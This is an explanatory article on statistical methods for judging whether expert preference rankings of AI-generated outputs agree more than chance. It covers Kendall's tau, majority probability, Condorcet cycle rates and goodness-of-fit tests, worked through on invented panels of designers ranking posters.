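# Testing whether expert rankings of AI outputs agree more than chance

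## What is being tested when experts rank AI outputs?

AI developers rely on people's opinions to judge outputs that a computer cannot check against a correct answer, such as posters, summaries and advice. They ask people to compare several outputs and record their preferences. Each recorded preference, called a preference label, is either a judgement that one output is better than another or a ranking of several outputs. Developers train models on these labels and use them to compile public league tables.

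Even expert labelers often disagree. They may differ on details but share a broad view, or they may disagree so much that their labels look random. Telling these cases apart requires statistical methods from two older fields: the study of rank correlation, which measures how similar two orderings are, and social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

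### Five designers and four posters

For example, four image generators each produce a poster for a jazz night from the same prompt. Five designers judge the posters, labeled A, B, C and D. Each designer works alone and doesn't know which generator made which poster. Together they form a panel, which is a set of raters who judge the same outputs.

The designers could put the four posters in order, or they could make pairwise choices, picking the better of two posters at a time. Four posters make six pairs, so the panel would make thirty choices in all. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of professional designers' preferences among AI-generated graphics, used pairwise choices. For each pair, a designer read the prompt, saw two images side by side and clicked "I prefer left" or "I prefer right". The researchers then converted each designer's six choices into a ranking.

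A ranking always implies a set of pairwise choices. Someone who ranks four posters A, B, C, D has chosen A over B, A over C, and so on. But pairwise choices don't always imply a ranking, because one person's choices can form a loop, called a circular triad, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Four posters form six pairs, so there are 64 possible patterns of choices. Only 24 of them match a ranking, and each of the other 40 contains a circular triad.

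Suppose the five designers rank the jazz posters like this:

| Designer | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | C | B | D |
| 3 | B | A | D | C |
| 4 | A | B | D | C |
| 5 | C | A | B | D |

Counting votes pair by pair gives the panel's majority preferences. A beats B by 4–1, C by 4–1 and D by 5–0. B beats C by 3–2 and D by 5–0, and C beats D by 3–2. With five raters and no abstentions, no pair can tie. Here the six majority preferences form a single order, A, B, C, D, although only Designer 1 gave exactly that ranking.

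### Where the labels go

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use preference labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses to prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual method, which relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If two responses have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developers adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. Direct preference optimization, a newer method, uses the same labels without a reward model. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI had labelers rank between four and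 nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise labels per ranking. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that those labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

League tables of AI models rely on the same kind of judgement. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site ranks the models by using the votes to calculate a single Bradley–Terry score for each. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) points out that these scores determine how often any model should beat any other.

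Arena's votes also give a reason to ask people to compare outputs instead of grading them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed votes on pairs of models that did not change. During 2024, the share of "both are bad" verdicts on the same pair rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. Arena cannot measure agreement on a given pair of answers, because visitors write their own prompts and usually nobody else votes on the same two answers. Measuring agreement requires a panel whose members all judge the same outputs.

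Even when a panel ranks the outputs, its disagreements may not be used to train the model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that many prominent projects keep only the majority's verdict on each pair and discard the rest as noise. In the jazz example, B's 3–2 win over C would then count as much as A's 5–0 win over D. Discarding the minority's votes is sensible if there is one right answer that each rater sees imperfectly, but harder to defend if the raters want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives reasons to expect problems, since people judge under particular instructions, within a culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable annotators may simply disagree.

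### One verdict on several qualities

Posters add a further complication because a poster can succeed in one respect and fail in another. Suppose all five designers on the panel rank the four jazz posters A, B, C, D on typography (the choice, spacing and alignment of the lettering) and B, C, D, A on colour. All five then agree that poster A has the best lettering and the worst colours.

When the designers are asked which is better overall, A or B, the three who care more about lettering pick A and the two who care more about colour pick B. The resulting label, "A is better than B", does not record A's poor colours, so a developer who trains an image generator on such labels will reward the colours along with the lettering. An analyst who sees only the 3–2 vote may also think the panel can barely agree, when the designers agree completely on both lettering and colour and differ only in how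 much weight each deserves.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the problem is worse for graphic design than for photo-style images. They say a few fairly objective cues, such as plausible anatomy and a match with the prompt, account for most preferences between photo-style images, so one label captures most of what matters. They see design as having several partly independent qualities, and therefore had designers rank outputs on nine criteria, two of them overall preferences. The example above is invented because each criterion had its own set of prompts, so the same designers never judged one poster on both typography and colour.

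### How consistent raters produce an inconsistent majority

Differences in weight can also send a majority round in a circle. Take three new posters, A, B and C, and three designers. The first goes by typography and ranks them A, B, C. The second goes by layout and ranks them B, C, A. The third goes by colour and ranks them C, A, B. The votes fall as follows:

| Pair | Designer 1 (ABC) | Designer 2 (BCA) | Designer 3 (CAB) | Majority |
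|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A, by 2–1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B, by 2–1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C, by 2–1 |

The majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each designer's own ranking is consistent. The loop appears only in the combined votes, because a different pair of designers makes up the majority each time: designers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A.

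This is a Condorcet cycle, named after Nicolas de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the example has no Condorcet winner, an option that beats or at least ties with every other option in a head-to-head vote. Whoever sets the order of a knockout contest can therefore choose the best poster, because the one that enters last always wins. If A meets B first, for example, A wins and then loses to C. Scores can't represent the cycle either, since no three numbers can make A higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A.

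When there are four outputs, a cycle can involve only three of them. If every designer had also ranked a fourth poster, D, first, D would be the unanimous winner, and A, B and C would still form a cycle below it.

### What random raters would produce

Suppose the five designers never look at the jazz posters, and each picks one of the 24 possible rankings at random. An analyst could process these rankings exactly as before. Every pair of posters would have a majority, because five votes cannot tie, and some poster would have the best average rank or share it. Over a whole set of prompts, one image generator would probably come out ahead, and the analyst could print a league table. Zhu and colleagues likewise note that random rankings would have the same shape as their real data, and that no conventional descriptive report would reveal that they were random.

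Five designers who ranked outputs at random would still sometimes agree unanimously. On any one pair, each designer would be equally likely to prefer either output, so the probability that all five agree is 2 × (1/2)^5, or 1 in 16. Eighty prompts with six pairs each make 480 pairs, so random rankings would produce 30 unanimous verdicts on average. To judge whether a real panel's unanimous verdicts mean anything, we need to know how many there are beyond the 30 or so expected by chance.

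The test compares the experts' rankings with what we would expect if they ranked at random. A null hypothesis describes how the data would arise if the effect we are testing for were absent, precisely enough that we can calculate with it. The random-rater null is the hypothesis that each rater picks a ranking independently of the other raters, with every possible ranking equally likely.

A p-value measures how badly the data fit the null hypothesis. *The ASA Statement on p-Values* (2016) informally describes it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. For a unanimous vote on one pair of posters, the p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06. If all five designers instead put the same poster last, the p-value is smaller. Under random ranking, each of the four posters has a (1/4)^5 chance of receiving all five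 last places, so the p-value is 4 × (1/4)^5 = 1/256, or about 0.004. Such a result gives some reason to think the designers' rankings depended on the posters.

The p-value of 0.004 is calculated by assuming that the designers were guessing, so it cannot be the probability that they were. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to such errors, rejects reading it as a 0.4% chance of guessing. A small p-value is also evidence against the test's assumptions taken together, but it doesn't identify which one is wrong. For example, five raters who copied from each other would produce a tiny p-value, as would five bored raters who always clicked on the left-hand image, if everyone saw the pairs in the same arrangement.

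A large p-value does not prove that raters are guessing. Many researchers reject a null hypothesis only when the p-value falls below 0.05, and five raters voting on one pair cannot reach that threshold, because even a unanimous 5–0 vote gives a p-value of 0.06. Researchers therefore pool the results of many prompts before testing.

### Agreement and cycles can come apart

Researchers can ask whether a panel's raters agree with each other more than random raters would, and whether the majority's preferences are free of cycles. In the three-designer example, both answers are no. Every pair of posters splits the designers 2–1, so only one of the three possible pairs of designers agrees on each. That makes 3 agreements out of 9, where random raters would average 4.5. Two more invented panels, each with five designers and four posters, show that low agreement and cycles are separate properties.

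| | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | ABCD, ABCD, BCAD, BCAD, CABD | ABCD, ABCD, ABCD, DCBA, DCBA |
| Vote splits | three 5–0, one 4–1, two 3–2 | six 3–2 |
| Agreements between two designers | 44 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Majority preferences | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A; all beat D | A beats B beats C beats D, with no cycle |

The figure of 60 comes from ten pairings of designers on each of six pairs of posters, and random raters would average 30.

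Panel X agrees far more than chance would predict. All five designers ranked D last, the 1-in-256 event described above. But the panel's majority preferences contain a cycle among the other three posters, because the designers agree only that D is worst. The panel's agreement rate is 73%, about the same as the rate among InstructGPT's labelers, so a group with a rate that high can still have cyclic majority preferences on some prompts.

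Panel Y's five designers agree less than random raters would on average, because their two camps hold exactly opposite views and every vote splits three to two. The majority preferences still form a consistent order from A to D. Anyone who saw only that order would take it for a consensus, though two of the designers reject every step of it.

The absence of a cycle on one prompt is weak evidence of agreement. Five random raters judging four outputs avoid a cycle more often than not, and they occasionally produce a unanimous vote. To tell whether a panel's cycles are unusually rare or common, researchers have to calculate the cycle rate, which is the share of prompts on which the majority preferences contain at least one cycle, and compare it with the rate expected from random raters.

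## How do Kendall's tau and majority probability measure agreement?

Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of outputs two raters order the same way, while majority probability is based on how many raters prefer the more popular of two outputs. When every rater ranks every output, both measures use the same votes, so when one is high, the other nearly always is too. The panel of five designers and four jazz posters is small enough to calculate both by hand.

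### Kendall's tau for two raters

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* traces the measure to Gustav Fechner and others, who discussed it around 1900. The statistician Maurice Kendall rediscovered it in 1938. To calculate it, an analyst takes every pair of items and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. A pair in the same order is concordant, and a pair in opposite orders is discordant. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

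tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Designer 1 ranked the posters A, B, C, D and Designer 5 ranked them C, A, B, D. They compare as follows:

| Pair | Designer 1 prefers | Designer 5 prefers | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | same |
| A or C | A | C | opposite |
| A or D | A | A | same |
| B or C | B | C | opposite |
| B or D | B | B | same |
| C or D | C | C | same |

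Four pairs are concordant and two are discordant, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 1/3. Identical rankings give +1 and exactly reversed rankings give −1.

Abdi (2007), in *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, interprets tau as the probability that two rankings order a randomly chosen pair of items the same way minus the probability that they order it oppositely. The proportion of pairs on which they agree is therefore (1 + tau)/2. A tau of 1/3 means agreement on two pairs in three, and the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers would correspond to a tau of about 0.45.

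Every pair counts equally. Swapping the two best posters lowers tau by 1/3, and so does swapping the two worst, but a client who will print one poster cares only about the first swap.

The formula also assumes that nobody declares a tie. The designers in *TASTE* could not declare ties, but many rating tasks allow them. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, so it adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. A version called tau-b shrinks the denominator to compensate, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, recommends it for data with ties. In *The Statistical Analysis of Ranked Data*, Rider (1952) works through two rankings of six objects with several ties, for which tau-b is 0.81. The uncorrected version would give 10/15, or 0.67.

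### What two random raters would score

Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, obtained the chance distribution by holding one ranking fixed and comparing it with every possible ranking. Four items have only 24 rankings, and Rider lists them all with their scores:

| Tau | −1 | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 | +2/3 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings out of 24 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

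If the second rater picks a ranking at random, the probability of each tau value is its count divided by 24, whichever ranking the first rater chose. The average tau is 0 because the table is symmetrical. The variance is the average squared tau, which is (2 × 1 + 6 × 4/9 + 10 × 1/9)/24 = 26/108, or about 0.241. Abdi's general formula, 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)), gives the same figure for n = 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.49.

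A spread that wide makes a single tau almost uninformative. Two random rankings have a tau of 1/3 or higher 9 times in 24, so Designers 1 and 5 have not yet shown that they agree more than chance. In Abdi's example, two experts rank four wines and disagree about only one pair. Their tau is 0.67, but random rankings do at least as well 4 times in 24, or 17% of the time. With four items, only a perfect match has a probability below 5%, at 1 in 24. Ranking more items would help. In Abdi's table of critical values, a tau of 0.47 is enough with ten items. A researcher who is limited to four outputs per prompt has to add raters and prompts instead.

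### Mean tau for a panel

Five raters form ten pairs of raters, and each pair has its own tau. Mean tau, written T, is the average of the ten. For the jazz panel they are:

| | Designer 2 | Designer 3 | Designer 4 | Designer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Designer 2 | | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Designer 3 | | | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| Designer 4 | | | | 0 |

The pairwise values add up to 10/3, so their average, T, is 1/3. The table also shows how agreement varies between pairs. Designers 3 and 5 disagree more often than they agree, while Designer 1 agrees with each of the others at least two-thirds of the time.

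To judge a T of 1/3, we need its spread under the random-rater null. Under that null, any two of the ten taus are uncorrelated, even if they share a designer, as the four involving Designer 1 do. Suppose we know Designer 1's ranking. Designer 2's ranking is still random, so the tau between them has the distribution in the table of 24, whatever Designer 1 chose. The same is true of Designer 3, who ranks independently of Designer 2. Knowing that Designers 1 and 2 agree therefore doesn't help predict whether Designers 1 and 3 agree. Two taus with no designer in common are independent because they depend on separate rankings.

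When quantities are uncorrelated, the variance of their average is their shared variance divided by the number of quantities. So the variance of T is (26/108)/10, or about 0.024, and its standard deviation is about 0.155. Random rankings on different prompts are independent, so the average of T over 80 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.155/√80, or about 0.017.

At that precision, the test can detect very slight agreement. An average T of 0.03 over 80 prompts would give a one-sided p-value just under 0.05, even though two raters would agree on only 51.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A significant result therefore doesn't establish that the raters agree enough for their labels to be useful.

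The jazz panel's T of 1/3 lies a little over two standard deviations above zero, but a normal table would give the wrong probability for it because T's distribution is lopsided. Any two taus are independent, but three need not be. If Designers 2 and 3 both give the same ranking as Designer 1, they must also match each other. But, as Rider points out, if judges X and Y rank in exactly opposite orders, a third judge Z cannot be the exact opposite of both. With five raters, T can reach +1 but cannot fall below −0.2. Averaging over 80 prompts removes most of this lopsidedness, and for a single prompt a computer can calculate the exact probabilities.

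### Majority probability

For one pair of outputs, majority probability is the larger of k/R and 1 − k/R, where k is the number of raters who prefer the first output and R is the total number of raters. With five raters, it can only be 0.6 (a 3–2 split), 0.8 (4–1) or 1 (5–0).

Under the null hypothesis that raters vote at random, the five votes are like five coin tosses, which have 32 equally likely results. Two are unanimous, ten are split 4–1 and twenty are split 3–2, so the average majority probability is (20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 + 2 × 1)/32 = 22/32, or 0.6875.

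Coin-tossing scores 69% rather than 50% on a panel of five because the analyst identifies the majority only after seeing the votes, and the winner always has at least three of the five. The effect is larger on smaller panels. Random raters average 0.75 on a panel of three, 0.6875 on a panel of five and about 0.62 on a panel of ten, so majority probabilities from panels of different sizes are comparable only after subtracting each panel's own chance baseline. Mean tau doesn't need this correction because its chance value is 0 for a panel of any size.

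Zhu and colleagues give the right chance distribution in their appendix, but a summary table in their main text lists its mean as 0.625 instead of about 0.69. The listed figure is 20/32, the probability of a 3–2 split, and may have been entered in the wrong column. A panel that averages 0.74 is about 0.05 above chance, but a reader who relied on the table would think it was more than twice as far above. The paper's significance tests compare the data with the distribution itself, so the error does not affect them.

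### Both statistics summarise the same votes

Mean tau can also be calculated without comparing any two rankings. Take one pair of posters on which the designers split 4–1. The four designers in the majority form six pairs of designers who agree with each other. The lone dissenter disagrees with each of the four. Of the ten pairs of designers, six agree and four disagree, and (6 − 4)/10 is +0.2. The same count for the other splits gives:

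| Vote split | Pairs of raters who agree | Pairs who disagree | Contribution to T | Majority probability | Chance under random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 10 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 2/32 |
| 4–1 | 6 | 4 | +0.2 | 0.8 | 10/32 |
| 3–2 | 4 | 6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 20/32 |

T is the average of these contributions over the six pairs of posters. A 3–2 vote counts against agreement because only four pairs of raters agree, three in the majority and one in the minority, while six pairs disagree. T therefore reaches its minimum of −0.2 when every vote splits 3–2.

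The jazz panel had two votes of each kind, and both statistics follow from that:

| Pair | Votes | Contribution to T | Majority probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 4–1 for A | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| A or C | 4–1 for A | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| A or D | 5–0 for A | +1 | 1 |
| B or C | 3–2 for B | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| B or D | 5–0 for B | +1 | 1 |
| C or D | 3–2 for C | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | | 0.333 | 0.8 |

The first average equals the 1/3 that came from the ten taus because both calculations count the same 60 comparisons between designers, of which 40 are agreements. The shortcut also works on real data. Across the nine *TASTE* criteria, 17.3% of votes were unanimous, 36.1% split 4–1 and 46.6% split 3–2. These shares give a mean tau of 0.152, equal to the average of the nine mean taus that Zhu and colleagues report.

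The two statistics do weight the splits differently. Moving one vote to turn a 3–2 into a 4–1 adds 0.2 to the majority probability, and turning a 4–1 into a 5–0 adds another 0.2. For T the first step is worth 0.4 and the second 0.8. In general, T depends on the square of the winning margin and majority probability on the margin itself. Panels can therefore tie on one and differ on the other:

| Rankings | Vote splits | Average majority probability | T |
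|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD four times, DCBA once | six 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The jazz panel | two 5–0, two 4–1, two 3–2 | 0.8 | 0.333 |
| ABCD three times, CBAD twice | three 5–0, three 3–2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Unanimity about D raises the third panel's T, even though the panel is evenly divided on everything else. The first panel has four designers who agree on everything and one contrarian.

T also estimates the average squared margin in the population from which the panel is drawn. Suppose the five designers are a random draw from a large population, 70% of whom prefer A to B. Two designers from that population both prefer A with probability 0.49 and both prefer B with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. The pair's expected contribution to T is the difference, 0.16, which is the square of the population's 40-point margin. If opinion divided 70–30 on every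 pair, we would therefore expect a mean tau of 0.16. This expected value is the same for any panel size, whereas average majority probability tends to fall as the panel grows.

Tau and majority probability are not independent tests, because they summarise the same vote splits. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe these two and the cycle indicator as testing the null "along three independent axes". If the share of unanimous votes is well above 2/32, both tau and majority probability will be high, and the second result adds little to the first. Majority probability is still worth reporting because it shows directly how often a developer's majority label rests on a single vote.

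### Kendall's u, Kendall's W and Krippendorff's alpha

Mean tau is older than its use on AI outputs, and it also goes by another name. The University of Tübingen's *Kendall's u coefficient of agreement between judges*, the manual page for a statistics program, credits the coefficient u to Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith, who published it in 1940 for judges who make pairwise choices. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), an augmented-reality study that compared colours in pairs, gives the formula. For s judges and n items, count every agreement between two judges about a pair of items, call the total Σ, and calculate

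u = 2Σ / (s(s − 1)/2 × n(n − 1)/2) − 1

The jazz panel has 40 agreements, so u is 80/60 − 1, or 1/3. T equals u for every panel, because with N comparisons in all, T is (Σ − (N − Σ))/N, which simplifies to 2Σ/N − 1, the formula for u. The minimum also matches the one in the Tübingen manual, which is −1/s for an odd number of judges s, or −0.2 for five.

The coefficient is the same whether judges compare pairs or rank all the items, but the significance test differs. Real Statistics' *Kendall's coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons* describes the test for judges who choose separately on each pair, and who may therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Real Statistics' *Kendall's coefficient of agreement u for paired rankings* uses a different test for judges who rank. With four posters, a judge choosing at random on each pair makes six coin tosses, while a judge ranking at random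 picks one of 24 orders. T varies more under random ranking, with a standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.129, so applying the paired-comparison test to rankings would exaggerate the evidence. Zhu and colleagues found no circular triads in the data they released, so the ranking null is the right one for *TASTE*.

Agreement can be weak even when the p-value is tiny. In the Tübingen manual's example, which uses choices between school subjects, u was 0.19 for boys and 0.08 for girls, and both p-values were below one in a trillion.

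Kendall's W, the coefficient of concordance, is better known. It uses only the total of each item's ranks. For the jazz posters these totals are 7, 11, 14 and 18; identical rankings would have given 5, 10, 15 and 20. W is the sum of squared deviations from the average total, divided by the largest possible value of that sum. Here that is 65/125, or 0.52. Rider shows that W is a rescaled average of Spearman's rho, another correlation between pairs of raters, which is based on squared differences in rank. With m raters, the average rho is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), or 0.4 for the jazz panel.

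W has two drawbacks for this purpose. The first is that its chance value is 1/m, not 0, so five random raters average 0.2. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) had five evaluators compare AI-written texts meant to counter a claim, and estimated W's chance value by shuffling each evaluator's ranking 500 times. The real W was significantly higher in eight of nine conditions. The second drawback is that rank totals can cancel out. If a large panel divided equally among the three rankings in the earlier Condorcet cycle, all the totals would be equal and W would be 0, while mean tau would be about 0.11. *Asymptotic Theory for Measures of Concordance* (Alvo, Cabilio and Feigin, 1982) compared measures of this kind against complete randomness and found that average tau was more efficient. That result concerns large numbers of rankings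 and may not carry over to a panel of five.

Krippendorff's alpha is common in studies that ask people to label data. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement between raters of the same item and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, but its value depends on how the analyst defines disagreement. If the labels are pairwise choices and chance disagreement is one half, alpha is 1 − 2D_o. The jazz panel disagrees on 20 of 60 comparisons, so this version gives 1/3, the same as T. If the labels are ranks and disagreement is the squared difference between them, alpha over many prompts comes close to the average Spearman's rho, which for panels like this one would be 0.4. So an alpha from one study and a tau from another are hard to compare without knowing which version of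 alpha the researchers used. Alpha also doesn't provide a p-value, so a researcher who wants one still has to work out what random raters would produce.

### Testing the whole histogram

The simplest test of the random-rater null divides the average T over all prompts by 0.017. Zhu and colleagues used a goodness-of-fit test instead, which compares the whole distribution of T across prompts with the distribution that random raters would produce.

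Five raters, each giving one of 24 possible rankings, can produce 24^5 sets of rankings, just under eight million, all equally likely under the null. A computer calculates T for every set and counts how often each value appears, which gives the exact distribution. The possible values lie on a scale from −0.2 to +1 in steps of 1/15. Multiplying each value's probability by 80 gives the expected number of prompts with that value. The chi-squared test statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over all the values, and a large total means a poor fit.

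Chi-squared is unreliable when expected counts are small, so Zhu and colleagues merged neighbouring values until each group had an expected count of at least five. Values of T well above zero are rare under the null, so many of them end up in the same wide group. The test therefore detects an excess of prompts with high agreement but barely distinguishes a T of 0.6 from a T of 1.

Here is the calculation on invented votes, with the vote split in place of T because it has only three values. Suppose an analyst picks one pair of posters at random from each of 80 prompts:

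| Vote split | Expected | Observed | (Observed − expected)²/expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 50 | 40 | 2.00 |
| 4–1 | 25 | 28 | 0.36 |
| 5–0 | 5 | 12 | 9.80 |

The total is 12.16. With three groups, random raters would produce a total that large about once in 440 tries, a p-value of 0.002. Most of the total comes from the unanimous votes, which are more than twice as common as expected.

Looking at the whole distribution reveals patterns that cancel out in an average. Suppose that on 20 of 80 prompts, all five designers agree which two posters are the best but split 3–2 over the order of the top two and again over the order of the bottom two, giving a T of 0.6. On the other 60 prompts, they divide as Panel Y did, giving a T of −0.2. The average T is then (20 × 0.6 − 60 × 0.2) / 80 = 0. A test of the average would not detect any departure from chance, although the designers are obviously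 not ranking at random. The histogram has one peak at the lowest possible value and another almost four standard deviations above zero, so the goodness-of-fit test would reject the null.

The test is sensitive to every kind of departure from chance, so it is less likely than a test of the average to detect a small, uniform rise in agreement. It also does not show whether agreement is above or below chance. A panel that split 3–2 on every pair of every prompt would fit the null as poorly as a panel that was always unanimous, so a researcher who rejects the null must still check that the average T is positive before claiming that the raters agree.

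### Why six pairs are not six observations

Putting all 480 votes from the 80 prompts into the chi-squared calculation would overstate the evidence. If the 480 votes in the invented example had the same proportions as the 80, every count and the chi-squared total would be six times as large, and the p-value would fall from 0.002 to about 1 in 10^16.

That calculation isn't valid because the six votes on a prompt come from the same rankings and therefore aren't independent. If all five designers rank A above B and B above C, they must also rank A above C, so the third unanimous vote adds no new evidence. The votes on any two pairs that share a poster are also linked, but more weakly.

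Tau varies more when the votes are linked than when they are independent. If two raters tossed a coin for each of the six pairs, the tau between them would have a variance of 1/6, or 0.167. For random rankings, the variance is 0.241, which is 1.44 times as large. For estimating average agreement, six linked votes therefore give only about as much information as 4.2 independent ones, and the 480 votes give about as much as 332. An analyst who treated them as 480 independent votes would understate the standard error by 17%.

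The problem affects a histogram of majority probability, where each prompt contributes six values, but not a histogram of T, where each prompt contributes only one. Zhu and colleagues describe no correction for it, but their conclusions are probably safe. They report p-values below 10^-10, and dividing the chi-squared total by 1.44 would turn a p-value of 10^-10 into roughly 10^-7. The same correction could make a borderline result non-significant. The safest remedy is to simulate many sets of 80 prompts with random rankings, calculate the same total for each set, and see how often it exceeds the real total. This accounts for the links between pairs because the simulated rankings contain them too.

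## How often do random raters produce a Condorcet cycle?

When five raters each pick a whole ranking of four outputs at random, their majority preferences contain a cycle on about 21% of prompts. This figure doesn't apply to other numbers of raters or outputs, or to raters who choose in another way.

Voting theorists have studied the probability of a Condorcet cycle since the 1950s. DeMeyer and Plott (1970), in *The Probability of a Cyclical Majority*, posed the question for a committee that ranks its options by majority rule, and Gehrlein (1983), in *Condorcet's Paradox*, surveyed the answers. Voting theorists call the random-rater null the impartial culture. A culture is a probability distribution over the possible rankings, and the impartial culture gives every ranking the same probability.

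Gehrlein and Lepelley, in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, note that researchers still use the assumption that voters choose at random, although it often draws criticism. The assumption suits a null hypothesis, which only has to describe what guessing would look like. It is a problem for predicting how often elections produce cycles, because real voters don't choose at random.

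### Counting the smallest case

If three raters each rank posters A, B and C, each rater can give any of six rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely sets of rankings. In one of the two possible cycles, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each of these three results requires at least two votes, so the cycle requires at least six. A rater can contribute at most two, because agreeing with all three results would produce a circular triad instead of a ranking. Every rater must therefore contribute exactly two votes, and each result must receive exactly two.

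Only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB agree with two steps of the loop, and each rejects a different step. Each step can lose only one vote, so each of the three raters must hold a different one of these rankings. There are six ways to assign the rankings to the raters. The loop in the opposite direction adds six more, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 1/18. The designers in the earlier example, who ranked by typography, layout and colour, had one of those 12 sets of rankings.

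The same reasoning works for five raters. Each step now needs three votes, so the loop needs nine votes out of a possible ten, and at least four of the five raters must hold one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. All five do in 90 of the sets that produce the loop, and exactly four do in 180. Counting loops in both directions gives 540 sets out of 6^5 = 7,776, a chance of 5/72, or about 0.069. This agrees with Gehrlein's survey, which gives the chance of avoiding a cycle as 0.93056.

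### Larger panels and more outputs

Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, lists the chance that one item beats all the others under random ranking. Subtracting those figures from 1 gives the chance that there is no overall winner:

| Raters | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items | 6 items | 7 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.160 | 0.202 | 0.239 |
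| 5 | 0.069 | 0.139 | 0.200 | 0.251 | 0.296 |
| 7 | 0.075 | 0.150 | 0.215 | 0.271 | 0.318 |
| 15 | 0.082 | 0.164 | 0.235 | 0.295 | 0.346 |
| Very many | 0.088 | 0.175 | 0.251 | 0.315 | 0.369 |

The number of items matters far more than the number of raters. With three items, going from five raters to an unlimited number raises the chance of having no overall winner only from 0.069 to 0.088. With five raters, going from three items to four doubles it. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, proved how fast the chance of an overall winner shrinks as items are added for a fixed panel. With five raters and a large number of items n, it shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), so making the list eight times as long cuts the chance to about a quarter.

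With three items, there is a cycle exactly when there is no overall winner. With four or more, there can also be a cycle among the items below the winner, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is higher than the table shows. For five items and very many raters, Harrison-Trainor's figures give a 0.47 chance of a cycle and a 0.25 chance of no winner. According to Gehrlein, *Voting Anomalies, the Number of Voters, and the Number of Alternatives* (Kelly, 1974) found that a cycle becomes more likely with each extra item when there are at least three raters, and with each extra pair of raters when there are at least three items.

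Cycle rates from different studies therefore can't be compared without their baselines. When five raters rank four outputs, guessing produces a cycle rate of 0.21, but with nine outputs it would leave 37% of prompts without even an overall winner.

### Four outputs and five raters

Four posters contain four triples: ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. Checking each triple is enough to detect any cycle, because if no pair is tied, a cycle through all four posters always comes with a cycle among three of them. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

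Each triple is cyclic with probability 5/72, because a random ranking of four posters is also a random ranking of any three of them. The expected number of cyclic triples on a prompt is 4 × 5/72, or 0.278. The chance that a prompt has at least one is lower, at 0.211 in Zhu and colleagues' simulation of 200,000 panels.

The two numbers differ because some prompts have two cyclic triples, which add two to the count of triples but only one to the count of prompts. If A, B and C form a cyclic triple, a fourth poster D adds no more if it beats all three or loses to all three, and exactly one more if it beats some and loses to others. A prompt can therefore have at most two cyclic triples. So the chance that a prompt has at least one must lie between 0.139, if cyclic triples always came in pairs, and 0.278, if they never did. The simulated value is about halfway between these limits.

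An exact calculation confirms the simulation. Gehrlein reports that DeMeyer and Plott found a 0.7896 chance of no cycle, and hence a 0.2104 chance of at least one. A simulation of 200,000 panels has a standard error of about 0.001, so the two agree. From the exact figure we can also work out how often each kind of majority pattern occurs:

| Majority preferences | Cyclic triples | Number of patterns | Chance under random ranking |
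|---|---|---|---|
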